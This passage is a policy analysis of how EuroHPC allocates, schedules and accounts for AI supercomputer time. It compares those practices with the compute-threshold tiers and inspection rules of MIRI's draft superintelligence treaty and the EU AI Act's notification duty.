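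The promised times also apply to different events. LUMI offers Playground users "access" within two working days but Fast Lane users "approval" within four. An approved company may still have to wait while the hosting entity opens its account. The JU uses both words for the same ten days in the Large Scale call.

### An hour late in July

Suppose the Lisbon startup is ready to apply for its 100-day training run in summer 2026. The Large Scale cut-off is Friday 31 July at 10:00. If the startup applies on time, it should have an answer by 14 August and could finish the run in late November.

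Instead, the startup submits the form at 11:00. EuroHPC JU describes the mode as having two cut-offs a month, but the 2026 calendar has none in August, and the next is on 15 September. Ten working days after that is 29 September, 60 days after the startup applied, so the run now ends in January.

At other times of year, missing a cut-off causes a shorter delay. The dates are mostly 11 to 17 days apart, so the longest wait is about a month, or 34 days over Christmas.

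Even so, a request for 50,000 GPU hours gets an answer in four working days, while one for 51,000 can take two months. A company just over the limit has a good reason to trim its project, which suits the JU well enough. Under a treaty, the same jump in waiting time would encourage developers to plan runs just below the approval threshold, where the authority looks less closely.

### Promised and actual times

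The JU does not seem to publish how long applicants to the AI modes actually wait. For the classical modes, some evidence suggests that the JU does not always keep to its limits.

The JU promises Regular users access within four months of the cut-off, but its planned schedules for two consecutive rounds exceeded that limit. For the cut-off of 5 September 2025, four months would have meant early January 2026, but the JU planned to start the allocations on 15 February, more than five months after the cut-off. It also planned to announce the results at the end of February, two weeks after the projects were due to begin, so one of those dates is presumably a mistake. The previous round, with a cut-off in March 2025, had a planned start 18 days beyond the four months.

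On 27 July 2026, EuroHPC JU listed the Governing Board's approval of projects from the twelfth Regular cut-off. That was probably the cut-off of 30 March. If so, the decision came within four months, but left only three days of that period to give the winners access.

Extreme Scale was probably slower. The Board's approval for the eighth cut-off, in spring, appeared on 17 November, more than six months after the cut-off date. LUMI gives that date as 27 April, while IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* gives 4 May. The Board may have decided somewhat before 17 November, though, because the JU posted seven of its decisions that day.

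The best evidence on startups is about what they want. Interface's *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026) drew on ten interviews in Poland, five of them with AI startups. Half of the respondents saw bureaucracy as a barrier to timely access. One startup wanted a decision within two to four weeks and access to the machine shortly afterwards. Poland's two AI Factories were not yet running, so the respondents were describing expectations rather than delays they had experienced.

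Large Scale would meet that startup's wish if the startup applied just before a cut-off, but in August it could take a month longer than the startup wants. Cyfronet, the computing centre that hosts one of the Polish factories, told Interface that it leaves commercial clouds to serve customers who need the fastest and simplest access.

### When a machine is full

All these times depend on the machine having free capacity. In the 2026 Large Scale call, EuroHPC JU told applicants that MareNostrum and LUMI-G, the GPU section of LUMI, were unavailable for new allocations because of "exceptionally high demand". The same problem arose in spring 2026, when EuroHPC JU closed Leonardo and MeluXina to AI for Science, leaving two of the four machines in that call. By December, it no longer named any closed machine but still warned that some might be unavailable.

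The two lists of closures have no machine in common. They may date from different weeks, but separate quotas could also explain the difference. Industrial AI and AI for Science each have their own share of the JU's time, so companies can use up their share of a machine while researchers still have some of theirs.

A call can stay open while some of its machines are closed. In May 2026, EuroHPC JU listed all three industrial calls as open, but an applicant who chose the right mode and wrote an excellent proposal could still have had no chance of getting time on MareNostrum. Meanwhile, a company with a routine chatbot could have got access to another machine in two days. The size of a request determines how the JU reviews it, but the JU can only award time on machines with capacity left.

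The JU advises choosing a machine that is still available. Moving from MareNostrum to Leonardo may be easy, but a company that has prepared its software for LUMI's AMD chips may have to rewrite parts of it, and the promised ten days do not include that work.

A few big projects can fill a machine's quota. The JU's wording and worked example leave unclear whether the monthly limit of 339,000 GPU hours on MareNostrum 5 applies to each Large Scale project or to all of them together. If the projects share the limit, the Lisbon startup's training run would take 54% of it, and a second run of the same size would not fit.

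Some very large projects get computing time by another route. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European project that develops language models, announced that it had received "strategic access" to more than 10 million GPU hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. That is more than twice the highest published ceiling for a Large Scale award and equals 200 full Fast Lane awards. All of these machines except JUPITER later appeared on one of the two lists of closures, although nothing published shows that this award was the cause.

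A similar route for projects of strategic importance would weaken a treaty, because governments would use it for the training runs they cared about most, which would often be the largest. The graded review would then apply mainly to everyone else.

Capacity can also go unused for legal reasons. Cyfronet's coordinator told Interface that startups could already use the EuroHPC half of each Polish factory for free, but not the national half, because Poland had not settled how to give companies free computing time under the EU's state aid rules.

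In August 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) signed a contract for LUMI-AI, a new supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland. Extra chips should shorten the JU's queues, since chips are what it lacks. Under a treaty, extra chips would lengthen the queues, because developers would propose more training runs and the authority would need more reviewers to keep up.

The treaty authority also could not handle high demand the way the JU does. When a machine is full, the JU can close it to new applications, and applicants can look for computing time elsewhere. If the authority stopped taking applications because its staff were busy, it would in effect ban every run that needed approval until they caught up. To avoid this, it would need reserve staff, or fees that rose with the number of applications and paid for more reviewers.

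### What silence means

In EuroHPC's modes, an applicant who gets no answer gets no access. EuroHPC JU lets Playground applicants onto a machine only after they pass both checks, so a startup that has had no reply after the two working days still has no login. Under the older AI call, EuroHPC JU (2024) emailed results, and applicants then had to accept their awards before getting access.

The JU hardly needs to enforce this rule because the hosting entity controls the machine. A developer under a treaty may own its chips, so it could physically start the day it applied. Inspectors would have to be able to detect an early start, or data centres would have to ask for proof of approval before running the job.

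Some notification laws do the opposite and let the applicant begin once a waiting period ends, as with certain work on genetically modified organisms. Suppose a treaty had a 30-day waiting period and its authority, like the Large Scale reviewers, took a break in August. A developer who notified the authority on 3 August could start training on 2 September even if nobody had read the notice.

Each rule also gives somebody a reason to exploit delay. When silence means permission, developers gain by filing during holidays or busy periods and by hiding the important facts in a long document. When silence means refusal, a government with influence over the authority can hold up a rival's project by making sure nobody answers. The government never has to give a reason, and the rival has no decision to appeal.

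A treaty could deal with the second problem by sending overdue cases to a higher body while the run stayed on hold. The JU's public call pages offer applicants no such remedy for late answers. A startup may lose a month as a result, but a state that suspected deliberate delay might stop cooperating with the treaty.

The treaty's drafters would also have to say when the time limit for a decision starts. For Large Scale it starts at the cut-off, and for Playground the JU promises a result within two working days of evaluation. Under a treaty, it would probably start when the authority had a complete application and pause while the developer answered questions. Without a limit on those pauses, an authority could delay a decision by asking more questions and still meet every deadline.

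### What reviewers can establish in the time

In two working days, a reviewer can look up facts such as the Lisbon startup's country and the chips its software supports, but has to take the company's account of the project largely on trust.

Four days give the reviewer time to ask a question and get a reply. The startup's Fast Lane request includes 8,000 GPU hours for failed runs. The reviewer could ask why it needs that many and compare the answer with the measurements from Playground. A treaty reviewer could similarly check a developer's FLOP estimate using the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run.

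A panel can read a proposal, seek advice and discuss it in ten working days, but an expert with ten proposals to read after a cut-off can spend at most a day on each. A treaty authority should therefore decide how many hours of expert work a large run needs before it sets a deadline.

With ten full days for one application, a treaty reviewer could study the training data, look at what models of similar size can do and question the people responsible for security. To confirm that the security works, someone would have to visit the data centre and try to get past its defences, which could easily take longer than the whole review.

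Even in the six months allowed for Extreme Scale, a reviewer could not find out what a new model can do, because the model does not exist until the developer trains it. If the startup proposed a model that finds security flaws in software, the reviewer could learn its purpose from the application, but the authority would have to test the model during or after training to find out how well it works.

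## How a running project is held to its allocation

Once the JU has awarded computing time, the hosting entity opens the accounts, runs the software that starts each job and deducts the hours used. The details vary by machine. This section mostly covers LUMI, hosted by the Finnish centre CSC, and Leonardo, hosted by the Italian centre CINECA.

### From award to first job

Each project has a principal investigator (PI), usually the person who applied. On LUMI, the body that allocated the time creates the project and invites the PI, who can then invite colleagues, according to LUMI's guidance for new users. The terms of use that LUMI (2026) approved in February require the PI to make sure that each new member's identity has been vetted.

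CINECA does more of the checking itself. According to CINECA's *Users and Accounts*, anyone who wants to use Leonardo must upload an identity document, sign the access policy and belong to a valid project. CINECA checks the details and sends login instructions within 24 hours. The PI is responsible for everything done under the project's account.

If the Lisbon startup puts three engineers on Leonardo, all three go through this process. Even then, to run a program on the GPUs, they must submit a job, which is a request for a certain number of chips for a certain time. Slurm, the scheduler on both Leonardo and LUMI, queues the job and starts it when enough chips are free. According to LUMI's *Batch jobs*, every job on LUMI must name the project whose allocation it will use, or Slurm rejects it.

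LUMI blocks direct connections to its compute nodes, as the training notes *Slurm on LUMI* (2025) explain. CINECA allows them only while the user has a job running, according to its *FAQ*. Ordinary users therefore cannot bypass the scheduler, which records their usage.

### How each host counts a GPU hour

A GPU node on LUMI holds four AMD modules, and each module has two halves that the scheduler can give to different jobs. LUMI's *Billing policy* defines a GPU hour as one whole module for one hour, so using one half for an hour counts as 0.5 GPU hours.

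The charge also depends on the queue. One queue gives out only whole nodes and charges four GPU hours per node for each hour, even if the program uses only half of one GPU. Another lets users reserve parts of a node, but charges extra for jobs that take more than their share of memory or processor cores. In LUMI's example, a job that reserves half a GPU for 24 hours with twice the usual memory is charged 24 GPU hours instead of 12.

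Leonardo charges for GPU jobs in CPU hours. CINECA's *Introduction HPC Resources* gives this formula for its GPU nodes, which have 32 CPUs and four GPUs each:

CPU hours charged = running time × nodes × largest share of a node reserved × 32

A job that reserves all four GPUs on one node and runs for two hours counts as 2 × 1 × 1 × 32 = 64 CPU hours. The job uses eight GPU hours, so each GPU hour counts as eight CPU hours on the account.

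The startup's planned training run, on 256 GPUs for 100 days, could appear in the accounts in any of these ways:

| Machine | What the startup means by "256 GPUs" | Nodes | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | 256 Nvidia GPUs | 64 | 4,915,200 CPU hours |
| LUMI | 256 whole modules | 64 | 614,400 GPU hours |
| LUMI | 256 halves | 32 | 307,200 GPU hours |

The two LUMI rows are easy to confuse because AMD's software lists each half of a GPU as a separate GPU, so an engineer could honestly report twice as many GPU hours as the host does. Discoverer's *SLURM GPU billing* explains that a GPU hour on Discoverer+, a EuroHPC machine in Bulgaria, is an hour on one Nvidia H200. It provides much more computation than a GPU hour on Leonardo.

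The hosts deduct reserved time from a project's allocation, so a frozen job uses up as many hours as a working one, and CINECA does not refund the lost hours. The hours deducted may therefore overstate how much computing a project did, which is the safer error for an inspector. If the records are complete, an inspector can multiply the reserved hours by the chip's top speed to find the most computation the project could have done.

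### When the hours run low

CINECA divides each award into equal monthly quotas. If the startup received 614,400 GPU hours for six months, its monthly quota would be 102,400. The training run uses 6,144 GPU hours a day and would exhaust the quota in under 17 days. The startup's new jobs would lose priority as the quota ran down, and for the rest of the month they would rank below those of projects with quota left. The startup might hardly notice on a quiet machine, but the run could take much longer than 100 days on a busy one.

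On some machines, a project can keep running at low priority after it has used its whole award. Under its 2024 AI call, EuroHPC JU did not let projects increase their total award. But a project on Leonardo that has used up its allocation before its end date can ask CINECA to let it continue at the lowest priority. IT4Innovations, which hosts Karolina, has free low-priority queues with "no limit on resource overdraft", according to its *Resources Allocation Policy*.

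Some schedulers check the balance only when a job starts. On Sulis, a British machine outside EuroHPC, a job can start if the balance is above zero and then runs to the end, even if it uses more than the balance. Sulis' *Account budgets* warns that this can leave a project heavily overdrawn.

A shared supercomputer loses little from this, since low-priority jobs mostly use chips that would otherwise sit idle. Under a treaty, the same leniency would let a training run exceed its approved size. The scheduler would have to calculate the most compute a job could use before starting it, and reject any job that could go over the limit.

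Hosts are stricter about the end date. When a project on Leonardo expires, it can no longer submit jobs except for limited data analysis, and CINECA usually deletes its files after six months. On LUMI, members can still log in for 90 days to collect their data, according to an email reproduced in *Answers to user complaints*. The startup can download its model in that time and keep training it elsewhere, where neither host would have a record of the work.

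LUMI also cuts the allocations of projects that use too little. Its *Resource cut-off policy* (2026) reduces a project's total hours to 60% of the original award if the project has used 40% or less of them after six months. This applies only to non-industrial Regular and Extreme Scale projects, so the startup could leave most of its hours unused without losing any.

### How much, who and what for

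An inspector would want to know how much computing a project used, who used it and what for. The host's records are good evidence of the amount, fairly good evidence of who used it, and hardly any evidence of the purpose.

| Question | What the host records | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How much? | Chips reserved and running time | How hard the chips worked |
| Who? | Username, project and internet address | Whether the account's owner was the person using it |
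| What for? | Little beyond the job's name and command | What the program did and what the model learned |

CINECA's records break down each project's usage by day and user. In its sample output, one user submits 2,676 jobs in one day, so an inspector would have to work from totals and look closely at only a few jobs.

The totals can be wrong. CINECA's *Leonardo* (2024) told users that, after a fault on Leonardo, the centre had set the charge to zero for every job that ended between 21 and 28 March 2024. Users lost nothing, but anyone who relied on the balances would have concluded that those jobs had used no computing. An undated notice, CINECA's *Leonardo*, describes the opposite problem, in which wrong balances could make a project look expired and stop it from starting jobs. A treaty would need a permanent log of chips and running times, separate from the bill, so that waiving a charge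 would not erase the record of use.

LUMI tracks who did the work by keeping each user's identifier, IP address and times of use. But if two engineers share a login, their work appears under one name.

The purpose of a job is much harder to establish. Users choose their own job names, and a command such as "run the training script" could apply to almost any model. Suppose the startup stops training its insurance model halfway through and starts training one that finds security flaws in software. The same engineers could run the same script on the same 256 GPUs and change only the folder of training data, so the scheduler's records might look the same before and after the switch.

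### What the hosts' rules forbid

That switch would break the rules on either machine. LUMI defines a project's purpose before opening the account, and users may use the machine only for that purpose. CINECA's access policy (2024) has a similar rule. At both centres, the right to use the machine ends when the original purpose is no longer valid. LUMI's terms give no procedure for changing the purpose, so the startup would presumably have to go back to the JU.

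CINECA also forbids any use that the EU's AI Act does not allow, which the JU's founding regulation does not do. The Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but sets no limit on the size of the models that people may train.

Both centres prohibit sharing login details. CINECA calls usernames "strictly personal", and users at both centres must report any unauthorised use of their accounts.

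The hosts have some power to inspect projects. LUMI may access users' files to keep the service available and secure, for example to monitor for intruders or reproduce a fault, but it must protect their confidentiality. Its terms do not provide for routine checks that a project is doing what it promised.

Export control is stricter. In an annex to its terms, LUMI (2026) treats its computing services as dual-use (having both civilian and military uses) and takes responsibility for inspection and monitoring. If it suspects a breach of export rules or sanctions, Finnish law requires it to inform the foreign ministry. Users and the bodies that allocate time must also report suspected breaches to LUMI. A treaty could put the same duty on data centres, but because the duty depends on suspicion, it would do little unless someone looked for signs of a breach.

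LUMI can suspend a user's account without notice on a justified suspicion that the user has broken the rules. CINECA first notifies the user in writing, and may withdraw access if the problem continues or the violation is serious enough. For a large training run, a treaty authority would want LUMI's power to act at once, because a developer who received a warning could copy the partly trained model to another data centre before losing access.

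### Reports and the finished model

All three industrial modes require a final report, and Large Scale also requires a progress report. The JU's 2024 AI call gives an idea of what a final report involves. The PI had three months after the award ended to describe the results and give feedback on using the machine. If no report arrived, the JU could bar everyone in the research group from future awards. HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access* repeats this rule for other modes on the Slovenian machine.

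That penalty matters most to users who expect to apply again. A company that needed only one training run could ignore it. The report also comes too late to stop anything, since the company already has its model by then. The progress report is more useful because the JU can read it while the project still has compute hours that could be taken away. LUMI can also ask any PI for a progress report at any time.

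The published rules do not require anyone to compare the trained model with the application. The JU's staff could compare the final report with the application, and perhaps they sometimes do. But the developer writes both documents, so a company that had trained a different model could still describe the promised one in its report.

The scheduler's records would allow at least one better check. A common rule of thumb estimates the FLOP in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the fragments of text in the training data). Suppose the startup reports a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens:

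6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

Leonardo has older chips, so this example assumes that each sustains 1.5 × 10^14 operations per second, a lower rate than in the earlier MareNostrum example. In 614,400 GPU hours, the chips could perform about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The reported model accounts for only a quarter of that. Failed runs and slow software might explain the rest, but so might a second model the startup didn't report. A reviewer would have good reason to ask for the training logs.

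You cannot tell from the sum what the model is for, since an insurance model and a flaw-finding model need the same computation if they are the same size and are trained on the same amount of text.

### What an inspector could rely on

A treaty inspector who trusted the host could accept the scheduler's log of which chips each account reserved and for how long. The inspector could use the log to calculate an upper bound on a project's computation, provided it included free queues and any hours the host had written off. If the treaty counted a developer's separate awards together, the inspector would also have to add up the computation from each.

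The identity checks would need some confirmation, since a real passport doesn't show who is using an account months later. Confirming the developer's description of the model would take much more, because inspectors would have to see the training data and logs and test the model themselves.

Trusting the host is easier to justify at a EuroHPC centre than at a private data centre, because hosts such as CSC and CINECA gain little by hiding a startup's training run. A large AI company that owns its data centre would both run the job and keep the log, so it could delete entries or use chips that its scheduler does not manage. Inspectors like those MIRI's draft provides for would need evidence from outside the scheduler, such as their own count of the chips or the site's electricity use. If the log showed half the chips idle in a month when the site drew nearly full power, they would have reason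 to investigate.

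## How a treaty could permit, notify, authorise or prohibit training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement that MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025. Its fifteen articles are meant to stop every country from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council on which each has a veto, and other countries would join as parties. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would track chips and review training runs. In 2025 the drafters thought neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

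### The three bands in Article IV

Article IV of the draft sorts training runs by total FLOP. A developer may carry out a run of less than 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must report it before it starts, and inspectors must approve it. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP.

The middle band is an authorised tier, because no run in it may start until the inspectors have agreed in writing. A reader could easily mistake it for a notified tier, because the agreement calls its lower limit the Monitored Threshold. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 also describes runs above 10^22 FLOP as requiring "monitoring", and mentions the approval only further down. Once fully in force, the agreement would have no notified tier for training runs.

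The draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, which includes fine-tuning as well as training from scratch. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. The draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the total by switching to a less precise format.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which is any training after a model's first large run. The drafters wanted this limit because of existing models. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. A treaty can't recall those copies, but it can forbid people to improve them with a lot of extra training. The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the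 agreement as post-training. A company could therefore get approval to train a new model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but not to use the same amount to improve an old one.

The Lisbon startup's training run would use 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about eight times the lower threshold and a twelfth of the upper one, so the startup would need approval.

### What the report must contain

The report to the CTB must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the CTB may ask for other documents. The startup would have to let foreign officials look through its customers' insurance claims, which probably contain names and medical details. To protect such data, CTB staff would work under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and inspectors could not take away data or storage devices. If the startup did not give enough access, the CTB could refuse the run for that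 reason alone.

Each government must report training runs by any organisation within its jurisdiction. The startup is Portuguese and Leonardo is in Italy, so both countries might have to report the run, or each might assume the other had done so. The drafters leave many details to annexes, which would be a good place to settle who reports such a run.

Long training runs seldom go exactly to plan, so engineers often adjust them. The CTB would approve a set of small changes in advance, and the developer would have to report each one when making it. A bigger change would presumably need new approval, though Article IV does not say so.

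### Two approvals and a list of techniques

Inspectors from the United States and China must both be at the training facility and approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or ask for changes. Article IV of the draft does not limit the reasons for refusal or set a deadline for the inspectors, so either side could deliberately delay a run.

The two powers might avoid doing this to each other for fear of retaliation, since each can hold up the other's projects. Portugal has no such leverage. It could use the draft's dispute procedure, which requires a country to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But if the explanation did not satisfy Portugal, its next step would be to ask the Executive Council for help, and the Council's initial members are the same two powers.

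The inspectors also check the code against the AI Technique Whitelist, the CTB's list of approved training methods. Developers may not use a method in runs above 10^22 FLOP until the CTB has listed it. According to Scher and colleagues, an unlisted method would be evidence of research that the agreement restricts. EuroHPC's Large Scale panel counts innovation in a proposal's favour, but an inspector under this draft would have to reject a project whose innovation was in its training method.

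After training starts, the CTB may ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and for the finished model, so that it can test what it cannot judge from an application. If the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour, the CTB can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe.

All this would take a lot of inspectors. A cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab has. If a thousand labs each did one run a month just above the threshold, the two governments would have to approve 12,000 runs a year in person.

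### Exceptions and changes to the limits

The CTB can make exceptions for activities that its Director-General considers safe. The draft's examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under the CTB's oversight, or it can create a presumption that the CTB will approve certain kinds of runs in the middle band. Either member of the Executive Council can veto an exception.

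The top band is therefore prohibited only for projects without an exception, so who decides what counts as medical is very important. A model that reads X-rays is an easy case, but a large language model trained mainly on medical papers might also write software and give legal advice. The draft's rules on research include a test of whether the work would advance "general cognitive capabilities", and the CTB could apply the same test to training runs.

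The Director-General can change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

A developer who broke the limits would risk far more than a ban from future EuroHPC awards. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Other countries could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, a cyberattack or military strike on the data centre.

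### The rule for 16 chips

Article V regulates hardware separately. Any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a facility that its government has declared to the CTB and that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together on a job. The draft lists "every supercomputer" as an example, so it would cover all of EuroHPC's machines.

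Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

The rule applies whatever the chips are doing. The startup would be permitted to run a 10^21 FLOP experiment on Leonardo without seeking approval, but the CTB would still be monitoring the machine. It could use cameras, inspectors and power measurements, or ask the operator to declare what each job was and then rerun some jobs to check. If the CTB could not tell whether the chips were doing something forbidden, the operator would have to switch them off.

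Scher and colleagues chose the chip limit to fit the training thresholds. Suppose 16 H100s run at half their top speed, using 8-bit arithmetic:

| Total computation | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |

The drafters give the first and last figures, and the middle one follows from them. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore do a training run in the lower part of the middle band without approval or chip monitoring. The drafters accept this because the same cluster would need two years to reach the prohibited level. To catch smaller violations, they would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence services and short-notice inspections.

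### A notified tier in EU law

The EU's AI Act has a notified tier. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act classes such a model as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The company responsible (the "provider") must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

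Providers usually know how much computation a training run will use before it begins, because they have to plan the run and reserve the chips. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) therefore tells them to estimate the total before the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission. If it is below, they must keep track of the computation in case it later exceeds the threshold.

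The notice is shorter than the report in MIRI's draft. It should give the FLOP estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider reached it. The guidelines do not call for code or training data at this stage.

Suppose a company settles its plans for a run of that size on 1 March and starts training on 3 March. It must notify the Commission "without delay" and by 15 March at the latest, so training could be well under way before the Commission learns of it. The company does not have to wait for a reply.

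Notification brings further duties. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold.

The Commission can also add a smaller model to the class if the model's capabilities or impact are comparable. MIRI's draft has no similar provision for individual runs below 10^22 FLOP, although its research rules might forbid the work for other reasons.

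The two systems also treat specialised models differently. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model that can only transcribe speech. That model is not general-purpose, so it falls outside these EU rules. Under MIRI's draft, the same run would be at the threshold for the ban, and any larger run would need an exception.

The next table sorts both sets of rules into the four tiers. It leaves out exceptions, and the EU column applies only to general-purpose models.

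| Total training computation | MIRI's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Permitted | Permitted |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Authorised | Permitted |
| 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited | Permitted |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited | Notified |

The EU requires notification at ten times the training compute at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4, all of which the draft would have prohibited.

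### How the EU rules stand in late 2026

The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission says it can now demand information, test models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also require the provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict its sale or take it off the market. The Commission's list of powers does not include ordering a provider to stop a training run.

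The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil society groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves. The groups urged the EU to learn to check claims about computing use. The records that supercomputer hosts already keep would be useful for that.

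The 10^25 FLOP threshold has not kept up with the industry. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not promised one. The EU amended the AI Act that year through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes as a response to problems implementing the Act. The text from late July still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

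The Act's duties also depend on whether a provider places the model on the EU market, which can happen without a public release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned companies that the Act may cover a model they keep in-house, for example if they need it to provide a service to customers. A treaty on training could not depend on market placement, because a laboratory might train a dangerous model and never sell anything.

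### Other ways to draw the lines

MIRI's draft includes notification as a step towards the full agreement. An appendix describes six stages by which governments might get there. In the second, the United States and China tell each other in advance about major training runs above an agreed size, but neither needs the other's approval. They also exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, covering what each system is for, what it can do and where the data centres are. The bans come later, after the two countries have tested ways to check compliance. Scher and colleagues present this as one possible path and do not recommend it over others.

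There is a good case for starting with notification alone. Notices would show both governments how many large training runs there are, which they would need to know before deciding how many inspectors to hire. Each government could also compare the other's notices with its own intelligence to check how honest they were. Meanwhile, though, training runs of any size would continue.

In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed banning training above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and capping how fast a finished system may run. Below those caps, the level of review would depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is, with the strictest rules for systems strong in all three. This would match review more closely to the danger, but regulators would have to judge those qualities, which is much harder than counting operations.

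### Why the drafters count FLOP

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they use FLOP because developers can estimate computation before training, when nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities. The European Commission adds that this single number can serve as a proxy for both model size and the amount of training data.

FLOP limits also suit inspection because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, and a building full of them is much harder for a government to hide than a research idea.

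The drafters put the ban at 10^24 FLOP because they expected models trained below that level with the methods of 2025 to be safe. They set the limit a little below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art at the time, to leave a margin for better methods. They chose the lower threshold because models trained with around 10^22 FLOP had so far seemed harmless and a hobbyist was unlikely to reach that level by accident.

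The margin is hard to judge because, as the drafters admit, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They prefer a limit that is too low to one that is too high. Someone who thinks the danger is remote will see that limit as a ban on models that were already in everyday use in 2025. The drafters accept that their plan would give up useful AI, but argue that this is justified because even a 10% chance of human extinction would be too high.

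### Objections to compute thresholds

Two models of the same size can pose very different risks. The European Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Regulators can partly correct for this by making exceptions, as both systems do, or by picking out dangerous models below the threshold, as the EU does. But someone has to judge each exception, so the more exceptions there are, the less the system benefits from having a simple number.

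Better training methods are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. The two main thresholds in their draft are a factor of 100 apart. If progress continued at that rate, the time *t* in years for it to close the gap would be:

3^*t* = 100, so *t* ≈ 4.2

In a little over four years, a developer could use 10^22 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. A run that needed no permission would then produce the kind of model the treaty was meant to ban.

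The drafters therefore propose restricting research into better training methods, though they concede that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. The CTB would also test models from the middle band to see whether they were becoming more capable, and lower the thresholds if they were. But as the thresholds fell, inspectors would have to worry about smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers. The drafters do not think their thresholds would last without the research limits.

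The same progress gives the EU a reason to raise its threshold. The AI Act is aimed at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and as the whole industry advances, a fixed threshold catches more and more models that are no longer near the front. MIRI has a reason to lower the threshold instead, because it is worried about a fixed level of danger that becomes easier to reach each year. A treaty therefore could not simply copy the EU's threshold and its updates, even if it borrowed the notification procedure.

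Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, according to the estimate the drafters use. That equalled around two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make the thresholds obsolete before the CTB noticed, and an entirely different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start.

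A limit on training also does little about models that already exist. Developers can get better results from a finished model by giving it more computing time on each problem, which Scher and colleagues recognise as a weakness of their plan. Training needs much more communication between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could make training hard by allowing only slow connections between chips, but those chips could still run a dangerous model.

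In August 2025 the drafters thought this was manageable because it was not clear that the models of the time could do much to advance superintelligence themselves. They warned that monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited. According to the open letter that Uuk described in November 2026, the newest models, especially Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous abilities in cyberattacks. A treaty signed now would need rules for running models like these as well as for training new ones.

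## Whether the EuroHPC tiers match treaty tiers

EuroHPC sets its limits in GPU hours and MIRI's draft sets them in FLOP, so a comparison has to start by converting one into the other:

FLOP = GPU hours × 3,600 × operations per second achieved

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. The last term is the speed a chip sustains during training, which is well below its top speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips.

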